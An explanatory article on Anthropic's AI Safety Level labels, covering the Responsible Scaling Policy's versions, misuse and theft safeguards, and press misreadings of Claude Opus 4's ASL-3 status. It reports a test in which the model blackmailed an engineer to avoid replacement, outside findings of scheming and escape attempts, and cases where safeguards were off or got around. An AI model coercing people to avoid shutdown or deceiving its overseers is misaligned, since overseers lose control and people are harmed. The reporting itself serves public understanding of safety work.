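# Common misreadings of the AI Safety Level labels on Anthropic's models

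## How Anthropic's safety levels work

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of protections that Anthropic applies to its models. Anthropic announces a model's level when it releases the model, and journalists, commentators and users often shorten the announcement to a phrase like "an ASL-3 model", in which the number is the ASL label. The levels come from the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks from its own models, which it first published in September 2023 and has revised eight times since. Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" for models as well as for protections, so the label's meaning depends partly on its date.

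### The company and its policy

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. According to its Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), that purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its product is Claude, a family of large language models. In 2023 such models did little more than chat, but current ones also browse the web, write and run code, and carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction.

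Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company worried about AI has a reason to build it, because a developer that works carefully and publishes its safety methods puts pressure on competitors to match them. The RSP was partly an attempt to apply that pressure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

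Anthropic built the policy on conditional commitments, which require stricter protections if a model has a certain dangerous ability. The aim was to prepare for risks that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the policy but could emerge quickly, as it explained when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The 2024 and 2025 versions concentrated on two sources of such harm, which were help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and AI that does AI research and development (AI R&D) on its own. The second could speed up progress so much that nobody could test for new dangers in time. Anthropic also monitored the risk of sophisticated cyberattacks but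 did not set a threshold for requiring stronger protections. A separate Usage Policy covers misinformation, fraud and hateful content.

### Protections and thresholds

Each level has two parts. The Deployment Standard guards against misuse by people who have access to the model, both Anthropic's employees and its customers. The Security Standard guards against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, such as the filters on its own service. ASL-2 was the default for every Anthropic model until May 2025, and ASL-3 is stricter in both parts.

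Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, added two terms for deciding which level applies. A Capability Threshold is an ability that calls for stronger protections once a model has it or Anthropic cannot show that the model lacks it. Required Safeguards are the protections required at each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has four thresholds, two for each source of harm.

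A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic judges this by comparing attackers who have full access to the model with attackers who have only the online resources of 2023, assuming that both have funding and up to a year. A model that reaches this threshold requires both the ASL-3 security standard and the ASL-3 deployment standard. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected this threshold to require both ASL-4 standards, which it had not yet specified.

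AI R&D-4 is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and, instead of the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, an "affirmative case", in which Anthropic must argue that it has identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. AI R&D-5 is the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress, to roughly two years' worth in one. Anthropic put the ordinary pace at about a 35-fold yearly increase in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), so the threshold is about a 1,000-fold increase in a year. AI R&D-5 requires at least the ASL-4 Security Standard.

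The numbers in these names can be confusing because a model that crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold needs ASL-3 security. Crossing a threshold can also raise only one of the level's two parts, security or deployment.

### How a model gets its level

In early 2025, all of Anthropic's released models were under ASL-2. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of its policy, Anthropic begins with a preliminary assessment of a new model, which only determines whether the model needs full testing. Full testing is required if the model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it. That means either a gain on automated tests in risky fields equal to what four times the effective compute would bring, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, can also order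 full testing at their discretion. Otherwise, the model needs no further tests.

The comprehensive assessment has a demanding object. Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold even after outsiders have improved it with widely available techniques, barring surprising advances. The case has four parts:

- **Threat models.** Anthropic maps the most likely and most consequential routes to harm, including who would attack, how, and what now holds them back.
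- **Evaluations.** Tests must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and Anthropic must check that a poor score reflects the model and not a badly built test.
- **Elicitation.** Researchers try to get the most out of the model with the tools, prompts and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could afford. They test versions without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.
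- **Forecasting.** Anthropic estimates informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests.

As a shortcut, Anthropic can rule out both research thresholds by showing that the model cannot independently complete a wide range of software tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

Anthropic records the results in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the evidence is good enough to keep the model under ASL-2. If they choose to release the model, they send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

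If Anthropic cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it and applies the stronger protections. In a footnote to version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic allowed for "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still cannot rule the risk out. A model can therefore come under ASL-3 either because it has the ability in question or because tests did not settle whether it does, as with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

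Test results were often inconclusive. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end.

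Anthropic decides how strictly to apply the rule, because it assesses its own models. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but conceded that confident answers were getting harder and rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Williams and Freund, explaining the reasons for the 2026 rewrite, point out that Anthropic also had a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly protections or even a pause.

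Once a model needs ASL-3, Anthropic carries out a safeguards assessment, which examines the protections rather than the model. It must show that the protections hold up against persistent attempts at misuse (the Deployment Standard) and that the weights are well protected against most attackers (the Security Standard). Anthropic records the findings in a Safeguards Report, which the same two officers must approve and then revisit at least once a year. If the protections are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a weaker model for certain subjects. If it cannot do that, it must withdraw the model from use or, where security is the problem, delete the weights. It must also stop training models of equal or greater ability until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place.

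Alongside this work, Anthropic does a follow-up capability assessment to check that ASL-3 is enough. It uses the method already described, but measures the model against the next thresholds up. An ASL-3 release under these versions therefore requires a firm conclusion that the model is sufficiently far from the thresholds that would call for ASL-4, but not one about the thresholds for ASL-3 itself.

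### The policy since February 2026

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version; "ASL" names both models and protections |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "ASL" names protections only; Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards arrive; a reasoned case replaces pre-set tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds CBRN-4; splits the AI research threshold in two |
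| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; adds Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
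| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the automated-research threshold again; changes the coverage and internal sharing of Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 appears to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the most recent dated entry on Anthropic's policy page in November was a Risk Report from August.

Version 3.0 ended the scheme in which each threshold led to a numbered level. Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot keep the risk from AI low if its competitors do not take similar care, and that it might be impossible to achieve some of the protections envisaged for higher levels alone. Anthropic now lists the thresholds in a table, with what it plans to do about each one regardless of what others do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do by itself. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic dropped its commitment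 to pause along with the old scheme, though a footnote had always allowed an exception if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protections. They also stress that Anthropic lowered none of the protections already in place.

The table has four thresholds: helping people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons; replacing the rare experts needed to make new kinds; AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage; and automated research. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and also dropped its watch list for cyberattacks. "ASL-3" still refers to protections that Anthropic already has and plans to maintain or improve. For future protections, Anthropic abandoned numbered lists of controls as "overly rigid", and the table contains no ASL-4.

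Much of the information that readers might once have looked for in a model's safety level number now appears in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These reports cover all its publicly released models and some internal ones. They assess the risk that remains after protections are in place (residual risk) and must explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims in its case on misaligned AI alone, several of them with sub-claims.

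Anthropic can now meet a threshold without a new ASL number applying, as events in November 2026 showed. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Five days later, as Zinner reported, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. That threshold closely resembles the old AI R&D-5, which would have required at least ASL-4 security. Version 3.4 calls for security research, comprehensive logging of AI development and other measures, but no new ASL number.

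People without this background tend to misread the label in one of four ways. Many take it as a danger rating, on which an ASL-3 model is more dangerous than an ASL-2 model. Others think it means that Anthropic tested the model and found that it could help someone build a weapon. Some read the number as a score out of four, with ASL-3 one step from the top. And because Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, some take ASL-3 for a containment class, like that of a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes.

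## The label as a standard of protections

Anthropic currently uses "ASL-3" as the name of a set of safeguards, and a model's ASL label shows which set Anthropic applies to it. Anthropic has defined the term this way since October 2024, and its earlier definition was less clear-cut.

### Four definitions

In September 2023, Anthropic defined "ASL-N" in a footnote to version 1.0 of its policy. The term primarily meant "a specific set of safety measures", just as a biosafety level specifies the measures a laboratory must take. In the same footnote, Anthropic allowed a looser use it called colloquial, in which "an ASL-3 model" meant a model whose abilities required the ASL-3 measures but not yet those of ASL-4.

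In the main text, Anthropic reversed this order of priority. It defined ASL-2 as a class of models that "do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe" but show early signs of the abilities needed for one, and it put Claude 2 in that class. A model would be ASL-3 if it could raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe substantially above the level that search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it could succeed at half the tasks in a set that tested for early signs of self-replication. Either ability counted if the model had it immediately or could gain it through extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost.

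Anthropic added that it intended ASL-3 to describe a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, whether or not safety features kept the model from using them, which is nearly the opposite of the footnote. The footnote also fits ASL-1, the lowest level, badly. ASL-1 covered chess programs and language models from 2018 and required no measures, so the number could hardly describe anything except the system. Williams and Freund, summarising the first version, write that Anthropic gave the name "AI Safety Levels" to the required mitigations. This matches the footnote but simplifies the rest of the document.

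In October 2024, Anthropic narrowed the term "ASL" to mean only groups of technical and operational safeguards. Anthropic noted in the changelog for version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), under "ASL definition changed", that the term had "previously also referred to models". Anthropic gave abilities (Capability Thresholds) and protections (ASL Standards) separate names so that it could match particular safeguards to particular abilities instead of sorting whole models into broad categories.

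Under the older scheme, version 1.0, a model that passed the self-replication test would have been an ASL-3 model even if it had no unusual knowledge of weapons. Anthropic could not have released it until world-class experts had tried and failed to get catastrophic help with weapons or cyberattacks from it, spending dozens of hours on each subject. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that self-replication at the levels it had first considered did not require ASL-3 protections. The same model could therefore have been ASL-3 under the 2023 text and an ordinary ASL-2 release a year later.

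Version 2.0 also renamed one half of the standard. The 2023 policy had a category called "containment", which covered the risks of a model escaping by itself and of thieves stealing its weights. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a 2024 forum commentary, notes that the new policy dealt only with security, and adds that "containment" had meant little more than that at ASL-3.

The glossary to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force when Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, defines ASLs in the same words as the year before, as "technical and operational standards for safely training and deploying frontier AI models". It has entries for the ASL-2 Standard and the ASL-3 Standard but none for an ASL-2 or ASL-3 model. The number therefore refers to the measures, though a model's capabilities are usually the reason for applying them, and higher levels correspond to the stronger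 measures "required for more capable models".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added an appendix, "Notes on ASLs", which remains in version 3.4. In it, Anthropic says it uses ASLs to distinguish the levels of protection it maintains for existing models, but no longer to define what future abilities will require. For future abilities, it prefers to specify what kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover.

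The meaning of the term shifted slightly in the process. In 2025 the ASL-3 Standard was a list of requirements, and Anthropic had to show that whatever it built satisfied them. The 2026 policy refers instead to "ASL-3 protections", meaning the safeguards Anthropic built: classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access rules for trusted users, continual testing for weaknesses and security controls. For models that could help make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses. ASL-3 is now a minimum level of protection, and Anthropic may change the details as long as the result is no weaker.

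### Defences against misuse

ASL-2 relies largely on training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic also publishes a model card (a description of the model's abilities, limits and test results) and enforces its Usage Policy. It runs automated detection of harmful use, filters the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, and rewards people who report universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably make it disregard its constraints. Anthropic was already monitoring its own service in 2023, when it used a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to pick out harmful prompts and answers.

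Version 2.2 sets seven criteria for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic must map the ways someone could misuse the model catastrophically, and build several layers of defence so that one catches what another misses. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, must show that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get consistent help well beyond what other tools offer. Anthropic must also repair breaches quickly, state in advance what evidence would show that the system is working, set rules for giving trusted users a less restricted version, and meet the same criteria on its partners' platforms.

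The criteria don't prescribe particular tools. In 2023 Anthropic was more specific, promising, for instance, that it or its customers would keep the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days. It moved to broader requirements in version 2.0 so that it could adapt its methods as it learned more.

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the tools Anthropic chose for Claude Opus 4. The main one is a set of Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful material in real time. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses into three kinds: prohibited, possibly legitimate but related to the threat, and clearly permitted. It then generated artificial prompts and answers of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the harmful exchanges and let the permitted ones through. An attacker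 has to get past these classifiers as well as Claude's own training.

Other layers work more slowly. Offline monitors review exchanges afterwards, so they cannot stop a particular answer, but they are more accurate because they do not have to keep up with a live conversation. Anthropic uses them to estimate how often harmful exchanges get through and how often the classifiers block harmless ones. A bug bounty pays outsiders for universal jailbreaks that beat the classifiers. Anthropic ran an early round on Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the security company HackerOne before the launch. The company also works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation.

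When a new jailbreak turns up, Anthropic has a language model write many variations on it and trains a classifier to block them. It aims to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks. In Anthropic's research, this substantially reduced the success of attacks similar to those already seen, but helped less against other kinds.

Testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against these defences by the time of the release, and Anthropic expected people to find more. It has since done more of the searching itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October it declared that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding what all the bounty participants could find together.

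### Defences against theft

ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers. It consists of measures that a careful technology company might have anyway, such as supplier reviews, visitor logs, security keys, staff training, separated networks and rewards for reporting flaws.

ASL-3 security is meant to stop more capable thieves. When Anthropic announced the new protections in May 2025, it described them as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers and said they included more than 100 security controls. Many of these are also used by other security-conscious organisations. For example, company devices run only approved programs, and changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. Anthropic also sets decoys for intruders, and its October 2024 plans included fake model weights.

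An employee who needs access to the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. A thief who takes over one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights.

The more unusual control is a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, copying out a whole model would either take a long time or cause a burst of traffic that security systems can detect and block. In May 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary. It hoped to lower them until even an attacker deep inside its systems would have great difficulty removing the weights before someone noticed, and it thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

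The standard also covers staffing and partners. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 security to require 5–10% of its employees, and in May 2025 the figure was 5.2%. Companies that host Claude on their own systems must have equivalent controls.

### What ASL-3 covers

ASL-3 is narrower than its name might lead a reader to expect. As Anthropic defined and implemented it in May 2025, its scope was roughly this:

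| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All other subjects |
| Kind of help | Extended help through the stages of making and using a weapon | Single facts that are commonly available |
| Kind of jailbreak | Universal | Not universal |
| Outside thieves | Activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically; about ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
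| Insiders | Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it; insiders compromised by a state |

The real-time classifiers were even narrower. At first they covered only biological weapons, though Anthropic was considering extending them to some of the others. So for a time, a model's best-known safeguard could cover only one of the four kinds of weapon that had led Anthropic to apply the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

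Anthropic limited the kind of help the protections cover because of how it thinks an attack would go. Experienced biosecurity experts told it that making such weapons takes a great deal of knowledge and skill and often fails, so most of the danger from AI would come from repeated help over a long period. Anthropic gives the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin as an example of something outside the scope. The protections often block that question, but that is not their purpose, and a user who gets an answer has not shown that ASL-3 failed. A trick that works on one question but not the next is outside the scope for the same reason.

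Cyberattacks are a less obvious omission from Claude Opus 4's ASL-3 protections. In version 1.0, Anthropic required ASL-3 red-teaming to cover cybersecurity as well as weapons. From version 2.0, the Deployment Standard covers no fixed subject. Its test is whether Anthropic can withstand attempts to misuse "the capability in question", which depends on the threshold that triggered the standard. For Claude Opus 4, that was the weapons threshold. On every other subject the model had the ASL-2 protections, which remain in place when ASL-3 protections are added.

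The standard does not cover the most capable thieves because Anthropic reasons that they have little to gain from stealing the model. Further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. If a later model could help a state's weapons programme, this reasoning would no longer hold, and Anthropic would need stronger security.

Until May 2025, the only insiders explicitly outside the ASL-3 Security Standard were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." That month, when it first released a model under ASL-3, Anthropic used version 2.2 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore does not require Anthropic to stop the employees best placed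 to steal the weights. The two-person approval rule still makes theft harder for them, and Anthropic promised further work on the problem.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that the weapons threat it has in mind involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to bring about than a theft. It added that employees contribute little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. The argument is reasonable about the likelihood of theft but weaker about the consequences, since an employee who took the weights could publish them for anyone to run. The change gave "ASL-3" different requirements under the same number, though Anthropic had not yet released any model under that label.

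### "Under the ASL-3 Standard" and "an ASL-3 model"

When Anthropic announces that it has released a model under the ASL-3 Standard, it is saying that it has put certain safeguards in place and believes they meet certain criteria. "An ASL-3 model" sounds like a description of the model, and under the 2023 definition it was one, meaning that the model had abilities that required those safeguards. Anthropic does not always use the longer phrase, but the difference matters because either statement can be true without the other.

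Claude Opus 4 is the clearest case of a model placed under the ASL-3 standard without a finding that it had crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution and said it might go back to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold, which would have changed the label without any change to the model.

A model can also be ASL-3 in the colloquial sense without having ASL-3 safeguards. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned for the possibility that a model might reach the ASL-3 threshold during training, before those safeguards were ready. Anthropic would then lock down access to the weights and decide whether the danger justified deleting them. A stolen copy of a model released under ASL-3 would be in a similar position, with all the abilities of the original but without the classifiers and monitoring.

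Safeguards vary even among legitimate users. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from particular classifier blocks because biology research can closely resemble the work the classifiers are meant to stop. These organisations use the same model as everyone else, and it remains under the ASL-3 Standard, which allows exemptions for trusted users as long as other controls give equal assurance.

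A model's level could also change under the older, capability-based sense of the label. In another footnote to version 1.0, Anthropic said it measured risk against a baseline, so a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, because otherwise each developer could point to the others' dangerous models to justify its own.

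The short phrase is also ambiguous when only half of the level applies. For example, AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold, called for ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, so a model that had crossed only this threshold could have had ASL-3 protection against theft and ASL-2 protection against misuse. The security requirement is a little odd, since Anthropic also wrote that the threats behind AI R&D-4 generally depend on AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company rather than on theft. Anthropic addressed those threats with the affirmative case, which is not part of any ASL.

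A model's security and deployment standards can also differ during development. Anthropic treated the ASL-3 Security Standard alone as enough to continue training, whether or not the deployment protections were ready. If they were not, calling the model "ASL-3" would be accurate only for its security, and an accurate description would give a separate number for each standard.

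## The label read as a danger rating

Many people first came across an ASL label in May 2025, in news reports about Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Several reports treated the number as a measure of how dangerous the model was. This is partly right, because Anthropic gives stronger protections to models that could do more harm. But the harm a model could do without protections is different from the risk that remains with them in place. Reporters also linked the label to behaviour that has little to do with it.

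### The Axios sentence and its copies

Others copied the wording of Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, published on 23 May 2025. Axios wrote that Anthropic considered Opus 4 so powerful that it was classifying the model as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" The inner quotation marks suggest that the last three words are Anthropic's, but Axios did not name a document or explain what the risk was higher than. It added that Anthropic had taken extra safety measures as a result. Anthropic uses the level to refer to those measures, but Axios treated it as a finding about the model that led Anthropic to adopt them.

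A few lines later, Axios narrowed the claim, explaining that the ranking was largely about the model's ability to help rogue actors produce nuclear and biological weapons. It then reported blackmail and deception as further troubling behaviour.

*Anthropic's new AI bot can deceive, blackmail humans, deemed 'significantly higher risk'*, published by The Post Millennial, credits Axios for the story but leaves out the weapons, which Axios had used to explain the ranking. The Post Millennial moved the risk phrase into the headline, wrote that the ranking "came after testing revealed a series of concerning behaviors", and then described the blackmail test. Someone who read only this version would conclude that Anthropic had raised the model's level because the model blackmailed people.

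The sentence also reached a widely used online encyclopedia, whose article on Claude still had a version of it at the end of May 2026. Axios had said that the model got its classification because it was powerful, and that the classification meant higher risk. The encyclopedia's editors merged the two claims, writing that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it posed "significantly higher risk". They also called the scale a "safety scale", left out the mention of weapons, and added a sentence about the blackmail test shortly afterwards.

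Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* similarly says that models rated at ASL-3 "are considered more dangerous" and could contribute to weapons development or the automation of sensitive AI research. This is closer to Anthropic's policy because it at least names the right dangers. But Ynetnews also reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had told *Fortune* that Opus 4 might have met the ASL-2 standard, and that the company had chosen the stricter one voluntarily. If so, the ASL-3 label alone could not show that Opus 4 was more dangerous than a model under ASL-2.

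### What the reading gets right

The label is evidence about the model, because a model comes under ASL-3 when it has, or may have, a dangerous ability. Someone who knew only the levels of two Claude models should expect the ASL-3 model to be more useful to a person making a weapon, if neither had any protections.

A comparison in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report supports this. Anthropic credited Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model under ASL-3, with high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge. It judged Claude Sonnet 4, its most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, "noticeably weaker" in those subjects.

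This reading also has a basis in Anthropic's earlier wording. In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-2 models as not yet posing a risk of catastrophe, so anyone who learned the term then would naturally expect an ASL-3 model to pose one.

How dangerous a model would be without protections also matters in practice, because protections can fail and a thief who copies the weights escapes most of them. It is useful to know that a model's safeguards matter.

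A defensible version of the danger reading would be that Anthropic cannot rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a weapon if it had no safeguards. "Poses significantly higher risk" is much broader because it omits the uncertainty and the condition about safeguards. It also doesn't name the danger, so readers could supply their own, such as the blackmail many had just read about in May 2025.

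### Blackmail and deception

The blackmail occurred in a test that Anthropic built to put the model under pressure. Testers placed Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that a newer system would replace it and that an engineer involved in the decision was having an affair. According to Ynetnews, they left the model only two plausible options, accepting the shutdown or using coercion. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model used blackmail in 84% of test runs, even when it had information that its replacement shared its values.

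The Decoder opened its article by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as safety-critical "after tests revealed some troubling behavior", including blackmail and escape attempts. Its next paragraph correctly described ASL-3 as a standard with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear outputs. Each paragraph is reasonable alone, but together they make the weapons safeguards look like a response to the blackmail. The word "after", which The Post Millennial also used, gives the right order of events but misleadingly suggests that one caused the other.

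Anthropic's assessment at the time does not support that explanation. Anthropic concluded in the system card, its published report on the model's tests, that these concerns did not amount to "a major new risk", as Quartz reported. It judged the model's overall tendency to take misaligned actions (actions against its developers' intentions) to be comparable to that of earlier Claude models, which were all under ASL-2. A similar tendency could not explain a new level.

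*The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read* quotes Anthropic's reasons at greater length. The model had no coherent misaligned tendencies, generally preferred safe behaviour, and was poor at pursuing misaligned aims on its own if any arose. Anthropic did allow for "some potential increase in risk", because the model was more capable and people were likely to give it more powerful tools.

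The ASL-3 safeguards would also do little about blackmail. An email that threatens to reveal an affair contains no weapons material, so it should not trigger the classifiers. ASL-3 security is slightly more relevant, because limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems would slow any attempt to copy the weights, including one by the model itself. However, Anthropic designed the standard with human thieves in mind.

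The test results still matter. Apollo Research, which independently tested an early version of Opus 4, reported more scheming and deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even internally. Jan Leike, who heads Anthropic's safety efforts, told Axios that such behaviour justifies robust testing and mitigation. But Anthropic assessed this danger separately, in a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025. After reviewing Opus 4's abilities, behaviour and safeguards, it concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". Opus 4 therefore had both an ASL-3 label and a very low risk rating for the behaviour that had led newspapers to call it a significantly higher risk.

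### Potential harm and residual risk

Even for weapons, the label is not an estimate of risk. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic breaks each risk into the probability that something goes wrong, the harm to expect if it does, and the fraction of that harm that protections fail to prevent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed review of the document, calls this an accounting identity, which is true by definition but helps only if someone can measure the parts. The breakdown is still useful for seeing what the label leaves out, because the risk depends on all three factors. A stronger model raises the first two, and stronger protections lower the third.

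The following example applies the same idea to misuse. **Both models and all the numbers are invented.** Model B is more capable than Model A and has stronger protections. An "extra attack" is one that succeeds only because of the model's help, and the example assumes that every attack does equal harm.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year to get help with a weapon | 1,000 | 1,000 |
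| Extra chance of success per attempt, without protections | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Share of attempts that get past the protections | 50% | 2% |
| Expected extra attacks per year, without protections | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Expected extra attacks per year, with protections | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Model B is five times as dangerous as Model A without protections, but poses one-fifth as much risk as Model A when both are protected. Someone who took stronger protections as a sign of greater danger would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

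Which model is safer depends on the numbers, though. Model B is five times as dangerous without protections, so it is safer than Model A only if its protections let through less than 10% of attempts, one-fifth of Model A's share. A more capable model might also attract more attempts, which would lower that limit. The example therefore doesn't show that ASL-3 models are safer than ASL-2 models, only that the level alone doesn't determine which model is safer.

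A gap in the protections can also reverse the order. Suppose Model B's safeguards work exactly as in the table, but some attempts arrive by a route that has none. Once slightly more than 8% of attempts come that way, Model B is again the riskier of the two, even though its safeguards have the same name as before.

Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations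 with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even someone with basic training who wanted to build a known kind of weapon.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent during this period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. However, it also thought that other undiscovered problems were now more likely.

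In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers.

After finding the eleven-month gap, Anthropic revised its February assessment of this kind of risk from "very low" to "low". Nobody could have learned about the gap or the revision from the label, because Anthropic was releasing models under ASL-3 before it knew about the gap and has continued to do so since.

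Anthropic also releases some models in two forms that differ only in their safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in those fields must apply for access. Without safeguards, the two are equally dangerous. The risk from each depends on its safeguards and on who can use it, so a rating of the underlying model alone could not explain why only Fable is open to the public.

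### The label as a safety certificate

The opposite mistake is to take a higher safety level as a sign of a safer product. This is plausible because on many scales a higher level of safety is better, and a buyer comparing two Claude models might assume that the one at level 3 had passed stricter checks. But the mistake doesn't appear in any of the news reports discussed here, and it seems to be much less common in print than reading the label as a danger rating.

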